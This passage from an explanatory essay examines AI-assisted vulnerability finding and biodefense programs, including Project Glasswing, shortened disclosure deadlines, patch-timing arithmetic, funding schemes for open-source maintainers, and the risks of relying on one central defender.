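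OpenAI has its own programs for defenders, Daybreak in computer security and Rosalind Biodefense in biology. Nobody has shown that either has prevented an attack or an outbreak. This would be especially hard to show in biology, where deliberate attacks are so rare that decades could pass without evidence of whether a program works. Measuring delays in the response to natural outbreaks would be more practical. If a program helped laboratories produce a reliable test two weeks after sequencing a new virus instead of four, that would be a benefit even if no attack ever occurred.

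The best-documented success of AI biodefense so far may be the repair to DNA-screening software that Wittmann and colleagues organized.

### What a head start is worth

Tools that find flaws can help attackers as much as defenders, so supporters of early access argue that defenders should have them first. Anthropic initially kept Mythos Preview from the public for this reason. It still adjusts its models' safeguards for approved security professionals.

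A head start helps defenders less if they spend more of it waiting. Suppose attackers get equally good AI 180 days after defenders do. Reviewing a flaw takes 60 days and patching it takes 30, so organizations have 90 days to install the patch. If half of those still exposed install it every 43 days, 23 percent will be exposed when attackers catch up. Without the wait for review, 9 percent would be. With the review but a head start of only 90 days, the patch would come out just as attackers caught up, and every organization would still be exposed.

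It is also unclear how long the head start is. Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, early access gave the partners little that attackers lacked. Anthropic cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. These claims can both be true, because a model can be better at using flaws without being better at finding them. Any gap is probably closing. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that AI models found under 20 percent of the flaws in CyberGym, the set of flaws in real software, at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026.

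Anthropic says that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so it is also giving maintainers less time. Under its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, and others after 45, starting with flaws it reports from January 2027.

If someone else has a 1 percent chance of finding a given flaw each day, the flaw has a 74 percent chance of staying secret for 30 days and a 40 percent chance for 90. But publishing a flaw that has no patch tells every attacker about it at once. Cutting the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 therefore helps mainly if it makes maintainers work faster, or if users can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off the affected feature. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious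 bugs* (Zorz, 2026) notes that some serious flaws have already outlasted the 90-day deadline. Their maintainers may be too busy to meet any deadline.

Anthropic says it will allow more time where repairs are hard, as in critical infrastructure, and will include a suggested patch with its reports when it can. The new deadlines do not cover AI findings that no person has reviewed.

### Strong organizations go first

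Glasswing's first partners were mostly organizations that could already afford good security. If protection depends on the weakest defender, helping the strongest doesn't improve it. Supporters reply that these partners make software that weaker organizations use. For example, a village school that can't search its browser for flaws benefits when Mozilla does.

This reply is convincing for products that update themselves, but less so for products that each customer must update. It also doesn't apply to weaknesses the school created itself, such as a shared password.

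Access has widened since April. An expansion in June brought Project Glasswing about 150 more organizations (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). In October Anthropic combined the project with its program for approved security professionals and created three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). The same month it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. It also launched a program for power grids, water systems and transportation that includes on-site engineers. These engineers may matter most for weak defenders, because they can fix problems as well as identify them.

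### Paying the people who fix things

Free scans can make a maintainer's backlog worse. In late October, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because it was getting so many reports from all sources. Anthropic says it agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending them many findings. It also offers some of them six months of free access to its AI, and works with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that helps maintainers sort through reports. AI can help a maintainer work faster, but a volunteer with a full-time job may need to be paid for their time more than they need an AI subscription.

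Buterin has spent years on the question of how to pay for such work. In one of the methods he helped develop, quadratic funding, many small donations attract more matching money than a few large ones. In its simplest form, a project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … )²

where each c is one person's donation. If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000. If one person gives $100, it receives only that $100. This rewards projects that many people value, but few users have heard of the library that encrypts their messages. If only four people give it $25 each, it receives $400.

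Buterin acknowledges that the method can become a popularity contest. In his newer proposal, "deep funding", jurors answer easier questions, such as which of two components contributed more to a program. AI models estimate the answers for all the other components, and the system favors the models whose estimates best match the jurors' answers. If a library deserves 20 percent of the credit for a browser, and a small package deserves 10 percent of the credit for the library, the package gets 2 percent of the browser's money even if no donor knows it exists. Deep funding could direct money to neglected maintainers, but someone still has to provide the money.

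### When everyone depends on one defender

A central defense creates a single point of failure. Anthropic holds tens of thousands of unreported candidate flaws and details of thousands more that maintainers have not patched. Many of the candidates are unconfirmed or duplicates, but stealing the list would still save an attacker months of searching. The public ledger does not create this danger, because it represents each secret flaw with a hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets people check later what Anthropic knew without revealing it now. The backlog itself is a security risk, and the safest way to reduce it is to get the flaws fixed.

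A company with the best defensive tools has power over everyone who needs them, because it can decide which hospital, country or competitor gets access first. Glasswing fits poorly with Buterin's philosophy in this respect because it relies on Anthropic to choose well. Competing programs and open-source tools reduce dependence on a single company, but open-source tools are also the hardest to keep from attackers.

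Vendors can limit the damage from their own mistakes by releasing updates in stages. If a vendor with a million customers first sends an update to 1 percent of them and waits a day, a faulty update will crash 10,000 machines instead of a million. But if the update closes a flaw that attackers are already using, the other 990,000 customers stay exposed for an extra day. Vendors therefore need a faster procedure for emergencies, when mistakes are also more likely.

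Some protection removes a whole kind of flaw in advance, so it needs neither a central defender nor quick action by users. About two thirds of the CVEs (entries in the standard public catalog of flaws) that Anthropic's dashboard describes are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data where it shouldn't. Programming languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors, but at least one of those listed was in a file written in Rust. Rewriting old programs in such languages is slow and can introduce new errors. AI could make it cheaper, and users would get the rewritten program through an ordinary update instead of having to patch each of those flaws before an attacker found it.
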